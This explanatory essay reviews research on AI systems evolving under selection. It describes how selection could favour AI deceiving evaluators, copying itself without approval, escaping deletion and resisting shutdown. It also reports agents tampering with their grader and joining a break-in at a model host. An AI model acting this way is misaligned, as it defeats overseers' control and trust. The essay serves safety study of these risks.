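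Breeders don't always want docility. People bred pit bulls to be aggressive towards other animals, and Hendrycks worries about armies as well as companies. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight over the factory that builds them, and the winners reproduce. Boudry calls this a very bad idea. It would produce dangerous machines even though people had designed the contest.

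Domestication can also be incomplete or temporary. Dogs still bite sometimes, and cattle still struggle when someone tries to kill them. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews cases of feralisation, in which domesticated animals and plants return to living without human control, even though domestication often makes them less fit to live that way. AI systems have no wild ancestors whose instincts could return, but they learn from human writing, and Boudry accepts that they can imitate deceptive people.

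### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI may soon evolve in a fuller sense. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. Müller and his colleagues argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

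They also doubt that breeding is safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. Any imperfect control over reproduction selects for ways to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI developers also select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

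Slightly imperfect control can work for a while. Suppose an escaped program makes 20 copies of itself in a week and then stops, and defenders delete 96 per cent of the copies before those copies can replicate. Each program leaves 0.8 successors on average, so the lineage dies out. If defenders delete only 94 per cent of a new variant's copies, each program leaves 1.2 successors on average, and a lineage growing at that rate would be about 9,000 times its original size after 50 weeks. If one copy in 1,000 is such a variant, a single escape has about a 0.6 per cent chance of producing one that survives its first week. After 170 escapes, we should expect about one such survivor, although its lineage might still die out by chance.

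Boudry's response, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in PNAS in July 2026 together with a reply, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*. Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, and had covered much of the same ground in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The two sides agree on these points:

- Natural selection can act on software as well as on living things.
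- The danger depends on what people select for and on who controls reproduction.
- AI systems that evolved without human control would be a grave threat.
- They could be dangerous before they reached human-level intelligence.
- People will probably have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, without fully understanding how they work.
- Nobody should release self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

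Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close the ecosystem scenario is. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks today's systems are fully domesticated, and points out in replies to readers that computer viruses have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet, because defenders adapt too. This precedent is useful, but Boudry and Friederich write in their own paper that most computer viruses have no source of mutation, so it may not apply to programs that can rewrite themselves.

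Despite the agreement about judging AI by its behaviour, Müller and colleagues worry that tests will miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure, yet a billion uses would lead to about 1,000 failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a dog doesn't know when a breeder is assessing it, whereas the output of OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested more and more often during training.

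The main disagreement is about deception. Boudry holds that a deceiver must have something to gain. A moth with misleading wing markings has no intentions, but its genes become more common if the markings fool birds. Boudry says that a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is hard to accept if people choose which models to keep. A model that misled its testers could become the basis for the next one, and selection would then favour whatever misled them, even if the model had no intentions.

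### AI systems that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a theorem about this possibility. In the model, programs design their successors instead of mutating at random. A successor can be very different from its parent, and no lineage returns to an earlier program, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they control its fitness, the amount of computing power they give its descendants.

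Write yₘ(t) for the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ for its fitness, and Qₙₘ for the probability that it proposes program n. The amount of n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t),

with the sum taken over all programs m. Human choices enter through f, and the programs' designs through Q.

In the long run, a program's descendants matter more than its own performance. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, the first lineage is three times as large as the second. After three generations, the second is larger. Selection therefore favours programs that design good successors.

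Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program designs only successors slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever, because there are no better programs to select. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest value the lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself.

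Locked copies preserve progress that later designs might lose. Suppose 1 per cent of the successors of a program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and the rest, along with all their descendants, have a fitness of 1.5. The locked copies would make up half the population after 16 more generations. If fitness has no upper limit, new programs can keep overtaking the locked copies and producing many poor successors, so low fitness may keep returning.

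This theorem gives only limited support for convergence, because the highest fitness a lineage can reach depends on where it starts, and even lineages with equal fitness may consist of different programs.

To study deception, Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators. The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, evolution drives both parts to their highest reachable values. Suppose capability contributes at most 3 to fitness and deception at most 1. The fittest program has a fitness of 4, and an equally capable but honest one has 3. After ten generations of exact copying, the ratio of honest copies to deceptive ones falls to about 6 per cent of its initial value.

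The result depends on deception raising fitness overall. If evaluators gave a deceptive program no computing power whenever they caught it, and they caught it more than a quarter of the time, its average fitness would fall below 3. Selection would then favour honesty, but also types of deception that are harder to catch.

Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs reproduce. This could remove the advantage of deceiving people, but programs might still cheat on the tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

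The model's programs can't communicate, form alliances or reuse one another's code, and they don't respond to what people do. These simplifications matter because borrowing is common in AI development, and because people may change their tests after discovering deception.

### When helping people helps an AI lineage

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 18 November 2026) includes the human response that Harris leaves out, and comes close to the model Cowen asked for. In it, each AI instance (a fixed amount of computing power running a model) either spends all its resources on making more instances or diverts a fraction c of its resources to providing a service to people. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it provides the service, regardless of why it does so.

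If one lineage's service makes people richer and they buy more computers for every AI, all lineages benefit, but only the helpful one has given anything up. Selection then works against helpfulness. Helpfulness can spread only if people favour the lineages that help them.

One way to do this is through repairs. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault or shutdown can affect all of them. This happens with probability p in each generation, which lasts from about three months to a year. People then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. If people offer only repairs, selection favours an aligned share of

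f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

Here r is 2s − 1, and h_A/h_H is the ratio of the lineage's ability to restore itself to people's ability to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is how much helpfulness is worth as insurance against a breakdown. The second is the protection unhelpful instances get because people make mistakes, and the third is the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

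The table assumes a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown in each generation and a service that uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources.

| How often people restore aligned instances (s) | Lineage's own ability to restore itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 13% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

When the lineage can't restore itself, people need to be more than about 78 per cent accurate to sustain any alignment. If they are 95 per cent accurate, alignment disappears once the lineage's own ability reaches about 32 per cent of theirs.

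Direct rewards can do much more than repairs to promote alignment. Suppose people also give each instance they favour extra resources in normal times, worth a fraction B of its usual growth. Selection favours complete alignment when rB is at least c. With 95 per cent accuracy and a service that uses 5 per cent of resources, a reward of about 5.6 per cent is enough. This supports Cowen's suggestion that it matters a great deal which AIs people choose to copy.

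The partial shares in the table assume that instances choose independently, so a lineage can have some helpful instances and some that only make copies. But instances of the same model may all act alike, and selection would then favour either full alignment or none. With the table's numbers, 95 per cent accuracy would produce full alignment if the lineage couldn't restore itself, but none if its ability to do so were 0.2.

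Alignment may not last even if selection favors it at first. A lineage can put resources into repairing itself, or the number of AIs can grow until each gets too little help from people for it to matter. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help. Checking takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. If fewer people check, fewer AIs are aligned, and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

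Penalties can fail too. Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, while very strong ones increase the advantage of faking compliance or evading control. Alignment that depends on restrictions also tends to erode after people lift them, unless people keep rewarding aligned behaviour.

Partial alignment might not be enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones harm it. If both effects are equally strong, an AI population in which 40 per cent of instances are aligned does more harm than good, and the harm increases as AI becomes more common relative to people. Lo and Zhao show that AIs that can't restore themselves won't drive the human population to zero, because they decline along with the people who repair them. This limit doesn't apply to AIs that can grow independently.

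We can't use the model to estimate how close AI is to that point, because nobody has measured most of the model's quantities. It is most useful for identifying which facts to look for, such as who restores a failed system and whether helpful systems get more resources.

### How AI systems reproduce today

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking whether it can make new copies, pass on changes, vary, face selection, and act on the outside world through tools such as web browsers and cloud computers.

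People still do most of the selecting among AI systems. Harris wrote in April 2026 that humans control computing resources and can decide which programs to run, and Lo and Zhao wrote in November that people retain considerable influence over which AIs get deployed, funded and copied. The tests of self-copying show that this control isn't guaranteed. In the OpenAI evaluation, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although a break-in isn't reproduction, an escaped system would need similar skills to find somewhere to run.

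A model's successor may inherit an exact copy of its weights or only its training recipe, or it may learn from the model's outputs (distillation). In the last two cases, how much of the old model's behaviour it keeps depends on its designers. Agents can also pass on prompts, memories, tools and code. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent improves its own prompts, skills and memory while it works. Changes like these could accumulate without anyone training a new model.

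AI agents vary less than one might expect from the number running. OpenAI reported using about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in September 2026. If they all ran the same model with the same instructions, there would be no variation among them for selection to act on. Some variation does come from differences between companies' models, from adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and from models made by merging others. Müller and colleagues want regulators to treat such variants as genetic material.

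AI systems also supply some of the variation. Harris says they play a substantial and increasing role in designing their successors. This makes AI development less like ordinary breeding, in which animals don't design their offspring. But people still do much of the selecting as long as they decide which designs to run.

AI systems already evolve by Lewontin's minimal standard. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion because people copy models, the models vary, and the better ones are more likely to be reused. According to the paper, recent trends don't show a major transition, meaning a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. Present conditions are closest to the breeder scenario, although no single breeder is in charge. Companies, customers, investors and regulators all affect which systems spread, and they want different things.

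### What selection favours now, and what it could favour

The table compares the traits that selection is likely to favour now with those it would favour if AI systems could reproduce without human approval.

| Trait | When people choose what to copy | When systems copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to people | Strongly favoured | Favoured only if it brings in resources |
| Accepting shutdown | Favoured if customers or regulators want it | Usually a disadvantage |
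| Deceiving people | Favoured if testers rarely notice | Favoured if it prevents deletion |
| Needing little computing power | Favoured because it is cheaper | Favoured because it is easier to copy and hide |
| Finding new computers to run on | Rarely needed | Strongly favoured |

Customers don't always reward safety. Human Progress notes that some found cautious chatbots boring, so companies had a reason to make them less cautious. Business users may also prefer an agent that finishes a task over one that keeps stopping to ask permission. Selection by people therefore favours whatever they reward in practice, including flattery and good results on flawed tests. Training can favour similar behaviour in a single model before anyone decides whether to release it.

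If AI systems reproduced without human approval, selection would favour lineages that find computers, copy themselves and avoid deletion. These wouldn't necessarily be the most intelligent lineages. A large model needs a lot of computing power, which is hard to steal unnoticed, so a smaller program might spread faster. Manipulating a host doesn't require intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

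Escaped systems might not become hostile to people. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and that viruses often become less deadly over time. A program that ran on computers maintained by people would harm itself by destroying the electricity grid. Müller and colleagues are less optimistic, because people and AI systems use some of the same resources. A lineage that could maintain its own computers would lose less by leaving people short of electricity.
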